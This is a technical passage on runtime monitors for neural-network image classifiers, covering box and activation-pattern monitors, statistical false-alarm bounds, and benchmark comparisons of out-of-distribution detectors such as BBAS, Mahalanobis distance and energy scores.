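Let $R$ be the set of recorded vectors for a class and $A$ the accepted region. The monitor's construction ensures that $A$ contains $R$, so

$$v \notin A \;\Rightarrow\; v \notin R$$

A warning therefore guarantees only that the record doesn't contain this vector. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the vectors are distributed, so it holds in fog as well as in sunshine. Widening the region strengthens the guarantee. With a Hamming radius of γ, a warning means that every recorded pattern differs from the new one in more than γ bits.

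The claim about certification has some merit, because an assessor can check the guarantee completely by running every recorded image through the monitor and confirming that none causes a warning. But some statistical monitors pass the same test. A monitor that measures the distance to the nearest training vector warns exactly when no stored vector lies within the threshold, so its guarantee is just as certain. In the toy data, an ellipsoid with a threshold of 1.84 also contains all five training vectors. The guarantee holds whenever the threshold is loose enough to admit every recorded vector, and an engineer can choose such a threshold for any score.

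A warning doesn't imply that the prediction is wrong. On the MNIST digits with γ = 0, the network had correctly classified 89% of the images that caused a warning. At γ = 2, 31.66% of the images that caused a warning were misclassified, and Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka interpret this share as the probability that a decision with a warning is problematic. They assume in a footnote that the share stays the same in operation, so their interpretation also requires the test data to resemble the inputs in operation.

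The absence of a warning doesn't imply safety either. Henzinger and colleagues state that a vector's position inside a box doesn't establish whether it belongs to the same class as the recorded vectors. They suggest running another novelty detector in parallel to catch novel inputs whose vectors fall inside a box.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A monitor that accepts only the recorded vectors satisfies it, and so does one that accepts everything, like the toy pattern monitor with γ = 1. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka use validation images to choose γ between these extremes, and they expect those images to follow the same distribution as the images seen in operation. The choice of γ, which makes the monitor useful, therefore depends on the kind of evidence they consider hard to certify.

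### Warnings after convergence

Henzinger and colleagues call an abstraction converged if training on any further input of a known class would not enlarge it. They state as a proposition that a monitor with a converged abstraction accepts every correct prediction, so if it rejects a prediction, the input doesn't belong to the predicted class. This is why they take false alarms as a sign of too little training data.

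The proof starts with an input that the network classifies correctly. Adding its vector wouldn't enlarge the boxes of its class, so the vector is already inside one of them and the monitor accepts. The monitor therefore rejects only wrong predictions. The proposition mostly restates the definition of "converged", which amounts to "already contains every vector that a correctly classified input can produce". It places no limit on misses, since a box containing every possible vector has also converged.

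Henzinger and colleagues add that new training inputs can only enlarge the abstraction. This is true if the clusters stay fixed, but clustering again can open gaps between the boxes, as in the toy data.

It is hard to know when convergence has happened. If one familiar frame in 3,300 falls outside the box, there is still about a 5% chance that 10,000 independent familiar frames all fall inside. An engineer who saw this would conclude that the box had stopped growing, but a car processing ten frames per second would produce a false alarm every five and a half minutes on average. Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by enclosing the test images as well, but this provides no evidence about new images.

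More data reduces the total probability of cases absent from the sample but doesn't eliminate it. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that this probability is zero. It also cites a proof that, without restrictions on the distribution, no estimator of this probability is guaranteed to become accurate in relative terms as the sample grows. An engineer therefore can't distinguish a very small probability of unseen cases from zero.

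Covering most of the probability is also easier than finding the true set. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) separates these goals and measures how closely an estimate matches the true set by Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. A box could contain 99.99% of familiar vectors while a rare but legitimate scene, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume, produced a vector far outside it. To converge to the true set, the box must contain that vector too.

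A different assumption gives the opposite result. *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) analyzes a learner that accepts only what every hypothesis consistent with the data would accept. If the hypotheses are boxes, the learner accepts only what falls in the tightest box around the examples. Suppose the familiar vectors fill a box and everything outside it is novel. The tightest box around any sample then lies inside the true one, so the monitor never accepts a novel vector, and all its errors are false alarms. An engineer could then trust that any vector the monitor accepts is familiar, though a vector it rejects might be familiar too. Real features are unlikely to fill a box, as the empty corner in the toy data illustrates, so a real monitor raises false alarms and also accepts some novel vectors.

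### How often a fresh vector leaves the box

A box also supports a statistical claim, even though its designers assume no distribution. As in the calculation for small clusters, a single new value falls outside the range of $n$ exchangeable ones with probability at most $2/(n+1)$. A vector leaves the box if any of its $d$ values does so, and adding up the probabilities gives

$$P(\text{new vector leaves the box}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}$$

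For 40 neurons and 6,000 images, about the size of one MNIST digit class, the bound is 80/6,001, or 1.33%. For the five toy vectors, it is 4/6, or 67%. The bound applies to false alarms on new, correctly classified images of the class, because the box was built only from such images.

*Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) derives a similar bound for a broad family of optimization problems. Each sample is equally likely to be among those that determine the solution, and there are at most as many of these as there are decision variables. Fitting a box means choosing $2d$ limits, so at most $2d$ samples determine it. For a single neuron with continuous values, Wilks found the full distribution of the share of the population covered in 1941. The share between two ranked sample values follows a beta distribution, according to the R manual page for *tolIntNpar*.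 On average, exactly $2/(n+1)$ of the population falls outside the range from the smallest to the largest sample value.

Like the conformal false-alarm rate, the bound of 1.33% is an average over possible data sets. With independent samples, there are also bounds that hold with high confidence for the set at hand. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) prove that for two dimensions, the tightest rectangle leaves out at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the familiar points with probability $1 - \delta$, given at least

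$$\frac{4}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{4}{\delta}$$

examples. For at most 1% false alarms with 95% confidence, a two-neuron monitor needs 1,753 images. Sharper theorems exist in scenario optimization, a method that fits a set to samples and bounds the probability of leaving it. They limit the false-alarm rate of the 40-neuron box to about 1.6% with 95% confidence.

Researchers who verify control systems already use these theorems. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares several such guarantees for sets drawn around sampled system states. One method discards a few samples to shrink the set. A monitor built this way would lose the sure guarantee, because it would reject some recorded vectors, but its false-alarm rate would still be bounded.

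The bound grows with the number of neurons. Henzinger and colleagues monitored 283 neurons for MNIST and 826 for CIFAR-10, which would give bounds of 9.4% and 33.0% with one box per class. For the traffic signs, with 84 neurons and fewer than 1,000 images per class, the bound would exceed 16%, consistent with their judgment that they had too little data. Clustering raises the bound further. If a rule fixed in advance divides the 6,000 vectors of the 40-neuron layer among ten boxes, the boxes have 800 limits in total, and the bound rises to 13.3%.

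These figures are upper bounds. The real rates may be much lower, because one unusual image often sets the limits for many neurons at once, and because a ReLU neuron that often outputs zero has a minimum of zero, which no new value can fall below.

An engineer can get a better estimate by counting the recorded vectors whose removal would shrink the box. The toy data has three such vectors, (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27) and (0, 0.39), so the estimated false-alarm rate is 3/5, or 60%. No single vector determines the lower limit of the first neuron, because three vectors share the value zero. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) describes a formal version of this count, called "wait-and-judge", which computes the bound after the set is built. In general, this requires solving the problem again without each sample in turn, but for a box the two lowest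 and two highest values of every neuron are enough.

### How often a new pattern appears

A pattern record has no sides, but the same count works. Removing an image shrinks the record only if no other image produced its pattern. The estimated probability of meeting an unrecorded pattern is therefore

$$G = \frac{\text{number of patterns seen exactly once}}{n}$$

The Good–Turing estimate of the false-alarm rate at γ = 0 is the number of patterns that occur only once divided by the number of images. If 6,000 images produce 420 such patterns, about 7% of new familiar images should cause a false alarm. The toy patterns 11, 11, 01, 01 and 01 all occur more than once, so the estimate is 0%. If the monitor stored the exact feature vectors instead, all five would be different and the estimate would be 100%.

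*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the estimate to monitors that also accept inputs within some distance $r$ of a sample. $G$ is now the share of samples that are farther than $r$ from every other sample. Maurer points out that if a detector warns about points farther than $r$ from every sample, its false-alarm rate is the probability that a new point is that far away. With Hamming distance and $r = \gamma$, this detector is the pattern monitor with its comfort zone.

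If the samples are independent, the average of $G$ exceeds the average false-alarm rate by at most $1/n$, and its root-mean-square error is at most $\sqrt{7/n}$. For 6,000 images, the error bound is 3.4 percentage points. For the five toy vectors, it is more than 100 percentage points, so the estimate of 0% is uninformative.

Maurer also shows how to measure how close a record is to convergence. The engineer adds images one at a time and counts how many of the last $m$ were new when they were added. If none of the last 10,000 was new, the false-alarm rate is at most 0.09% with 95% confidence. The engineer can report this bound instead of claiming that the record has converged, which finite data can't support.

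### Why training images give the wrong rate

All these calculations require the recorded vectors to be exchangeable with new ones. Images drawn at random from one source are exchangeable, but the feature vectors of training images generally aren't exchangeable with those of new images. Training adjusted the network's weights to the training images only, so the network may process new images differently.

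The bound can fail badly in the extreme case of a neuron that has memorized the training set. If the neuron outputs 1 for each of 6,000 training images and 0 for every other image, its box is the single value 1. The formula then gives a false-alarm rate of at most 2/6,001, or 0.03%, but the actual rate is 100%.

Real networks have a milder form of the problem. The traffic-sign network used by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka misclassified 0.02% of its training images and 3.27% of its validation images. The stop-sign monitor had a warning rate of 32.92% at γ = 0. Too little data and the difference between training and new features could both contribute to that rate, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

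Using data held out from training solves this problem. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains that once training has fixed the model, its prediction errors on held-out data are independent draws from one distribution. The same reasoning applies to feature vectors. Henzinger and colleagues usually build the boxes from the training data but note that this isn't required, so an engineer can use held-out images instead.

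The engineer can also build the box around both the training and held-out vectors. Adding the training vectors can only enlarge the box, so the bound still holds, with $n$ as the number of held-out images, and the monitor still accepts every recorded training image. However, with 1,000 held-out images and 40 neurons, the bound is 8.0%.

Using the same 1,000 images as a test set can give a stronger result. The engineer builds the monitor from the training data, freezes it, and counts the false alarms on the held-out images. If there are five, the false-alarm rate is at most 1.05% with 95% confidence. This bound holds for a region of any shape and doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Conformal calibration similarly uses held-out data to set the threshold.

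A large holdout set leaves less data for fitting the model, while a small one makes the result vary more, as *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) describes for prediction intervals. Held-out images also stop being a fair test if the engineer uses them to choose the monitor's settings, because the chosen setting may have done well partly by chance. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka used validation images both to control γ and to report the monitor's error rates.

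### When the road differs from the test

Formal-methods researchers can rightly object that these rates may not hold in deployment. Unfamiliar snow invalidates the box bound, the Good–Turing estimate and conformal calibration, and nobody can predict how much the rate will change.

The sure guarantee still holds in snow, but only because it doesn't cover rates. The monitor may warn about every snowy frame or about none, and in both cases its warnings are "genuine" in the 2018 sense. The formal proofs in this field guarantee more. The robustness lemma still holds in snow, and so does an assume-guarantee proof that the monitor warns whenever the output could be unsafe. Both results apply to every input, whatever its distribution, and calibration provides no equivalent. Determining how often the monitor warns still requires statistical methods.

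Statistical methods can partly account for changing conditions. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) extends bounds for enclosing sets to every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the original. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The engineer must choose the distance beforehand, so an unforeseen event may shift the distribution beyond it.

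A monitor can also keep adjusting its threshold during operation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that predicts whether a car will violate a safety specification written in signal temporal logic. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, which widens its error bounds after a failure and narrows them after successes. It also uses incremental learning to update the predictor so that the bounds don't become needlessly wide. In two case studies on collisions, one with fixed obstacles and one with several moving ones, the method kept its probabilistic guarantee on out-of-distribution data, while other methods of measuring uncertainty did not.

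Adaptive methods need the correct answer soon after each prediction. A monitor can compare a car's predicted path with its actual path within seconds, but it gets no such feedback when a perception network misses a pedestrian in a camera image. The guarantee also covers only a long-run average, so it permits a cluster of failures just after conditions change.

Cheng later moved toward statistics. In the 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues no longer present enclosure as the route to certification. They find that the field lacks a rigorous method for designing and validating these monitors, and they call for principled data collection and better statistical estimates of how neurons vary together.

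The table lists the guarantees by kind of monitor. "Exchangeable data" means that new familiar inputs are exchangeable with the held-out ones.

| Monitor | Guarantee | Assumption | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score with a threshold from a Gaussian formula | A chosen false-alarm rate | Gaussian features with known mean and covariance | Misses |
| Novelty score with conformal calibration | False-alarm rate of at most α, on average | Exchangeable data | Misses; rates in particular conditions, such as night |
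| Pattern record or box, as built | A warning means that the vector is not in the record | None | Whether the prediction is wrong; false-alarm and miss rates |
| Converged pattern record or box | No false alarms | The region already contains every vector of a correctly classified input | Misses; whether convergence has happened |
| Single box around $n$ held-out vectors | False-alarm rate of at most $2d/(n+1)$, on average | Exchangeable data | Misses |
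| Pattern record from held-out images | A Good–Turing estimate of the false-alarm rate, with a known error bound | Independent draws from one distribution | Misses |
| Enclosure with a robustness margin | No warning within Δ of a training input | Correctly computed bounds | Whether the output is acceptable there; misses |
| Box with a proof about the later layers | Either a warning or an output that satisfies the property | A correct proof | Whether the first layers encoded the scene correctly; how often the monitor warns |
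| Certificate for a single prediction | The same answer for every input within radius ε | A correct certifier that accounts for rounding | Whether the answer is right; whether the input is novel |
| Certified novelty detector | Low confidence on every small change to a given novel image | A successful computation of the bound for that image | Other novel images; false alarms |
| Temporal formula over detector outputs | A warning when the reported outputs violate the formula | Correct object tracking | Objects never reported; properties nobody wrote down |
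| Temporal formula over quantities estimated from images, as in Hoxha and colleagues | With a chosen probability, the formula's margin is at least the estimate minus an error bound | New scenarios exchangeable with the calibration scenarios | The share of unsafe moments certified as safe; properties nobody wrote down |

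## Which monitors detect more in head-to-head tests

Almost none of these guarantees cover missed detections, so only experiments can show which monitor detects more. Few experiments run monitors from both communities on the same network and images. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) made such comparisons easier by combining 19 monitors, nine datasets and 15 trained networks in one program. The monitors include statistical scores such as energy, ODIN and nearest neighbors, as well as the box monitor and the Gaussian intervals with voting.

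### Nineteen monitors on one digit network

Monitizer makes some of its novel inputs by distorting familiar images, for example with noise, inverted colors or an adversarial attack, and takes others from separate datasets. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, of four of the scores on a network trained on MNIST digits. GradNorm scores an input by the size of the network's gradients.

| Novel images | GradNorm | Energy | Largest logit | Mahalanobis, on a GPU | Mahalanobis, on a CPU |
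|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with Gaussian noise | 89 | 65 | 35 | 62 | 55 |
| Digits with higher contrast | 20 | 41 | 59 | 64 | 46 |
| Digits with inverted colors | 0 | 21 | 79 | 100 | 12 |
| Digits after an adversarial attack | 100 | 94 | 6 | 82 | 61 |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 84 | 82 | 18 | 98 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 46 |

GradNorm was the best of the 19 monitors on Gaussian noise, but it ranked almost every inverted digit as more familiar than the ordinary digits. Azeem and colleagues conclude that an engineer must decide which kind of novelty matters before choosing a monitor.

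Comparisons between the columns are less trustworthy. An input's energy is close to its largest logit with the sign reversed, so the two scores should have almost the same AUROC. Instead, their AUROCs add up to 100 in eleven of the full table's twelve rows and to 99 in the other, which suggests that one score has the wrong sign. The Gaussian-interval column probably has the same error. It gives an AUROC of 0 for inverted digits, yet in another of the paper's tests this monitor rejected all the inverted digits while accepting 71% of the ordinary ones. A sign error wouldn't affect the finding about GradNorm, because it would only change 89 and 0 to 11 and 100.

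The Mahalanobis results depend on the processor, and AUROC can fall from 100% on one to 12% on another. Azeem and colleagues traced this to rounding differences of up to a millionth, which a standard function for estimating covariance matrices magnified to as much as 10,000. The drop therefore reflects the implementation more than the method.

### How to rank a yes-or-no monitor

Azeem and colleagues left the box monitor out of the AUROC table because it has no single threshold to vary, so it has only one false-alarm rate and one detection rate. If one monitor detects 60% of novel images with 5% false alarms and another detects 75% with 10%, which is better depends on how many false alarms an extra detection is worth.

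They did include boxes in a test of four monitors on MNIST. They tuned each monitor by random search to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The table gives the share of images that caused a warning.

| Monitor | Ordinary digits (false alarms) | CIFAR-10 photographs | Japanese characters | Inverted digits | Noisy digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 9% |
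| Gaussian intervals | 29% | 99% | 91% | 100% | 29% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 31% | 0% | 8% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 15% | 0% | 19% |

The Gaussian intervals detected far more than the other monitors, but they also raised almost nine times as many false alarms as the energy monitor. They warned about noisy digits no more often than about clean ones. The boxes warned about Japanese characters less often than about ordinary digits, which is worse than warning at random. Box monitors were useful on MNIST in earlier tests, so the random search probably produced poor settings.

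For a yes-or-no monitor with detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, one can still compute an AUROC by counting ties as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + d - f}{2}$$

For Japanese characters, this gives 81% for the Gaussian intervals and 64% for energy. But energy reached 82% in the earlier table, which used its full range of scores, so comparing a yes-or-no verdict with a graded score puts the yes-or-no monitor at a disadvantage.

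Comparing detection rates is fairer when every monitor is set to the same false-alarm rate. An engineer can do this with a box monitor by enlarging its boxes until, say, 5% of held-out familiar images fall outside them. The amount a box must be enlarged to contain a given vector is also a graded score, so AUROC can be computed for box monitors too.

### Clustered intervals at a fixed false-alarm rate

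Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, fixed the false-alarm rate when they tested Gaussian intervals computed within clusters. They set every monitor to warn about 10% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly. They then measured detection only on images that the network got wrong. These are the results for a CIFAR-10 network:

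| Images the network got wrong | Gaussian intervals, 2021 version | Gaussian intervals in three clusters | Mahalanobis distance, no clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 10.8% | 21.7% | 24.2% |
| Traffic signs | 19.0% | 39.0% | 57.0% |
| Textures | 4.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| Familiar images with salt-and-pepper noise | 5.6% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Familiar images with higher contrast | 20.0% | 32.4% | 42.5% |
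| CIFAR-100 images | 8.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

The 2021 version detected misclassified familiar images about as often as it raised false alarms, which is no better than chance. Clustering doubled the detection rate. However, the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical score, did better than the clustered intervals in six of the eleven categories tested, including misclassified familiar images.

Clustering made the Mahalanobis distance less effective. It detected 20.1% of misclassified familiar images with two clusters and 16.2% with three. This is probably because its covariance matrix already describes how neurons vary together, which intervals need clusters to do, so splitting the data only leaves fewer vectors for estimating each matrix.

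Clustering helped the intervals less on a traffic-sign network, where it raised detection of misclassified familiar images from 41.1% to 49.9%. Hashemi and colleagues also found that far fewer neurons can be monitored with little loss of detection. When they monitored only the most influential quarter of the neurons on CIFAR-10, the clustered intervals still detected 19.6% of misclassified familiar images.

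### Binary patterns in 308 experiments

Olber and colleagues compared binary patterns with statistical scores by running every method on the same 308 combinations of three image datasets, one for training the network, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. On VGG-16, binary patterns had the highest average AUROC at 91.4%, followed by the Mahalanobis distance at 88.4% and ODIN at 86.5%. On ResNet-50, binary patterns and ODIN were almost equal, at 85.7% and 85.6%.

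Results differ widely between image collections, which the averages do not show. For VGG-16 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, binary patterns reached 92.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 84.3%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, binary patterns reached 83.6%, well below ODIN's 91.5%.

Olber and colleagues also gave their own method an advantage. They tried 16 setups on each network, varying the number of layers and how they combined them, and entered the best ones in the comparison. The rival methods used their published settings. On VGG-16, only two of the 16 setups were more accurate than the Mahalanobis distance, so the reported lead in accuracy depends on this selection.

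### Box scores on OpenOOD

Yahiaoui and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison involving boxes, testing BBAS, their graded box score, on OpenOOD. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (200 of ImageNet's classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on all thousand classes (ImageNet-1K). For the CIFAR networks, the far images are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and the near images come from Tiny ImageNet and whichever CIFAR collection the network wasn't trained on. The ImageNet networks have their own near and far collections.

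In the tables below, "predicted class" means BBAS using only that class's boxes, and "averaged" means BBAS averaged over all classes by softmax probability. Both use the exceedance count. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The first table gives the AUROC for far images.

| Score, far images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
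|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 90.7% | 77.8% | 90.1% | 85.2% |
| ViM | 93.5% | 81.7% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| SCALE | 86.4% | 81.4% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| Mahalanobis, 2018 | 89.7% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, 2021 revision | 92.2% | 82.9% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbors | 93.0% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.2% |
| BBAS, predicted class | 94.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 91.8% |
| BBAS, averaged | 94.5% | 88.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |

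The second gives it for near images.

| Score, near images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 72.1% |
| SCALE | 84.8% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| Mahalanobis, 2018 | 84.2% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 55.4% |
| Mahalanobis, 2021 revision | 89.8% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 90.6% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
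| BBAS, predicted class | 90.7% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 75.5% |
| BBAS, averaged | 90.7% | 80.0% | 83.6% | 78.6% |

On far images, averaged BBAS comes first on three benchmarks, with its largest lead on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K it comes third, behind SCALE and ASH (95.7%), the older method that SCALE builds on. On near images, it ties with nearest neighbors on CIFAR-10, does slightly worse than the plain softmax score on CIFAR-100, and trails SCALE on both ImageNet benchmarks.

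With the threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, the monitors below all raise too many false alarms for use in a car, and near images are harder than far ones. For far images on CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate is 20.1% with averaged BBAS, 24.3% with nearest neighbors and 31.7% with the softmax score. For near images on ImageNet-1K, it is 59.8% with SCALE, 65.7% with the softmax score and 66.2% with averaged BBAS.

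The figures for the rival methods come from their own papers and from OpenOOD's public rankings, and some may not be comparable. SCALE's AUROCs are 98.7%, 95.0% and 91.7% on three of the four far collections for CIFAR-10, but its average over all four is 86.4%. That average implies about 60% on the fourth, so the figures may come from different networks. The comparison also omits some strong competitors, such as Mahalanobis++ and the method in *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which beat 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

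Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested BBAS on two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. On these models, it monitors only the output of the last encoder block.

| Score | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, far | ViT-B/16, near | Swin-T, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 86.0% | 86.3% | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| ViM | 92.8% | 93.2% | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis, 2021 revision | 92.6% | 92.3% | 80.1% | 78.3% |
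| Nearest neighbors | 90.8% | 89.4% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| BBAS, predicted class | 90.5% | 90.8% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| BBAS, averaged | 92.0% | 93.0% | 82.3% | 83.0% |

BBAS has the best results on near images for both transformers, while ViM is slightly ahead on far images.

The monitor is quick to build and run. On CIFAR-100, building it took 60 seconds: 46 to run the training images through the network and 14 to cluster the results. Computing the boxes took less than a tenth of a second. Scoring the whole test set added 0.8 seconds to the network's own 4 seconds. Yahiaoui and colleagues published no times for the other methods, so these figures don't show which is fastest.

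With 22 clusters for each of 100 classes, BBAS stores 2,200 boxes, while the nearest-neighbor method stores 50,000 training vectors. BBAS saves less memory than these counts suggest because it monitors many more values per image. If both monitored convolutional layers have 512 channels, as the last ones in ResNet-18 do, the boxes hold about 16 million numbers and the training vectors about 26 million.

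### Boxes, layers or scoring

BBAS differs from nearest neighbors in the layers it monitors as well as in the shape of its accepted region. To separate the two effects, one can compare the methods on the same layer, the one before the output:

| Novel images | Nearest neighbors | Boxes, same layer | Boxes, plus two convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
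| Near CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Far from CIFAR-100 | 82.4% | 83.5% | 88.0% |
| Near CIFAR-100 | 80.2% | 79.6% | 77.5% |

Boxes and nearest neighbors differ by at most about a percentage point when they monitor the same layer. The convolutional layers account for most of the boxes' lead on far images and for their loss on near CIFAR-100 images. Yahiaoui and colleagues didn't test nearest neighbors with these layers added.

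Other evidence suggests that the convolutional layers contain useful information. Many networks average each channel over the image just before the last layer, which hides strong responses from just a few neurons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that familiar images are more likely than novel ones to produce such responses. Its score uses them directly and needs no enclosing set.

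More layers don't help every method, though. On far out-of-distribution images for CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance has an average AUROC of 89.7% when it uses a single layer and 73.9% when it combines several. The multi-layer version's AUROC is 99.2% on digits but only 52.5% on scenes.

BBAS's results also depend on how it summarizes each channel. For CIFAR-10, using only the fraction of active positions gave 95.8% on far images, compared with 94.5% for all the summaries together. For CIFAR-100, the fraction alone gave only 72.1% on near images.

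By contrast, the values that Yahiaoui and colleagues use for clustering hardly matter. The four choices they tried gave between 94.1% and 94.5% on far images for CIFAR-10. The clustering method matters more. K-means, which the original box monitor uses, did worse than the method chosen for BBAS. With that method, more clusters improved the results on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened them on near images for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so small clusters give unreliable minimums and maximums.

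On ImageNet-1K, much of the improvement comes from scoring. Averaging over classes raises AUROC from 91.8% to 95.1% for far out-of-distribution images and from 75.5% to 78.6% for near ones. The average is weighted by softmax probabilities, so some of the gain may come from the network's own uncertainty rather than from the boxes.

The transformer results are the best evidence that the boxes themselves improve detection. BBAS adds no convolutional layers there, and even without averaging it beats nearest neighbors by 7.9 percentage points on near images for ViT-B/16. But the boxes are specific to each class, while the nearest-neighbor search covers all classes together, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region's shape either.

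### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

In all these tests, researchers chose the novel data in advance. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) advises choosing novel data that represents what the model could encounter in the real world, and lists commonly used pairs of datasets, such as digits with clothing and CIFAR-10 with house numbers. A driving network is more likely to encounter fog or spilled cargo than handwritten digits. A monitor that detects images far from the training data may also only be recognizing a different style of picture, as the results for the fraction of active positions suggest.

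Tuning can make monitors look better in tests than they would be on unexpected inputs. Monitizer tunes monitors on the same kind of novelty it tests them on, although it uses different images for the test. OpenOOD also supplies novel images for tuning. According to *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), these are Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks. Both collections also appear in the test data.

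The damage seems limited on OpenOOD. The same 2026 study tuned five statistical detectors with familiar images only, and the results were generally comparable. Lee and Kang likewise found no drop from tuning a single constant on the validation images. Yahiaoui and colleagues used no tuning images, but they compared different layers on the CIFAR test collections before choosing two, so their settings were not entirely independent of the test results.

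A good monitor can also score badly if the class used as novel was in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes such a case in a test on documents, where the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. Retraining the network without that class raised the AUROC to 91.1%. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no such cases, so this problem probably doesn't affect the OpenOOD results.

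Small images are a more persistent limitation. MNIST digits measure 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR photographs 32 by 32, and each usually shows a single object. ImageNet photographs are larger, but the network still gives each one a single label. Settings that work on these photographs may not transfer to other data. Researchers had developed and tuned most of the methods on CIFAR and ImageNet, so *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), which also tests detectors on medical images, had to search for new settings on each benchmark.

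## Whether a monitor should detect novelty or error

OpenOOD and most other benchmarks score a monitor on how well it recognizes images from a different dataset, whether or not the network gets those images wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions, and that novelty is a poor proxy for error because networks fail on some familiar inputs and succeed on many novel ones. The objection applies equally to monitors that use boxes, on-off patterns or statistical scores.

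### Two targets for the same monitor

Let $f(x)$ be the network's prediction for an input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the right answer. Guérin and colleagues define the network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection means rejecting exactly the inputs outside $D_f$. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means rejecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Retraining the network changes which inputs an OMS detector should reject, but not which inputs an OOD detector should reject. Guérin and colleagues use the two terms to describe what researchers test a monitor on, not how it works, so researchers can test the same box monitor on either task.

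Detecting novelty and detecting error conflict in two cases. A perfect novelty detector misses the network's errors on familiar inputs, and it raises a false alarm when the network classifies a novel input correctly. These false alarms occur when the classes stay the same but the conditions change. They can't occur with novel classes, since a network that can output only "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog.

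Novelty also has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and the accuracy of a ResNet-34 network fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No rule determines at which step the images stop belonging to the training distribution. By contrast, it is easy to check whether a prediction is right if the images are labeled.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

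Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house numbers as in-distribution datasets, and paired each with nine sets of OOD images. Three sets contained novel classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the in-distribution images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two networks per dataset, this made 54 scenarios.

Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every familiar one. In the 18 scenarios with novel classes, its median recall, the share of the network's errors that it caught, was below 93%. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions. They conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

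By their accuracy figures, the network tested on 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 brightened to the level where accuracy is 55.2% would make 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the brightened images. The perfect detector would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but it would also reject 5,520 correct predictions.

Recall depends heavily on how common novel images are. If 1% of 10,000 inputs show a novel class, the network makes 100 errors on those inputs and about 624 on the familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would then catch just 14% of all errors.

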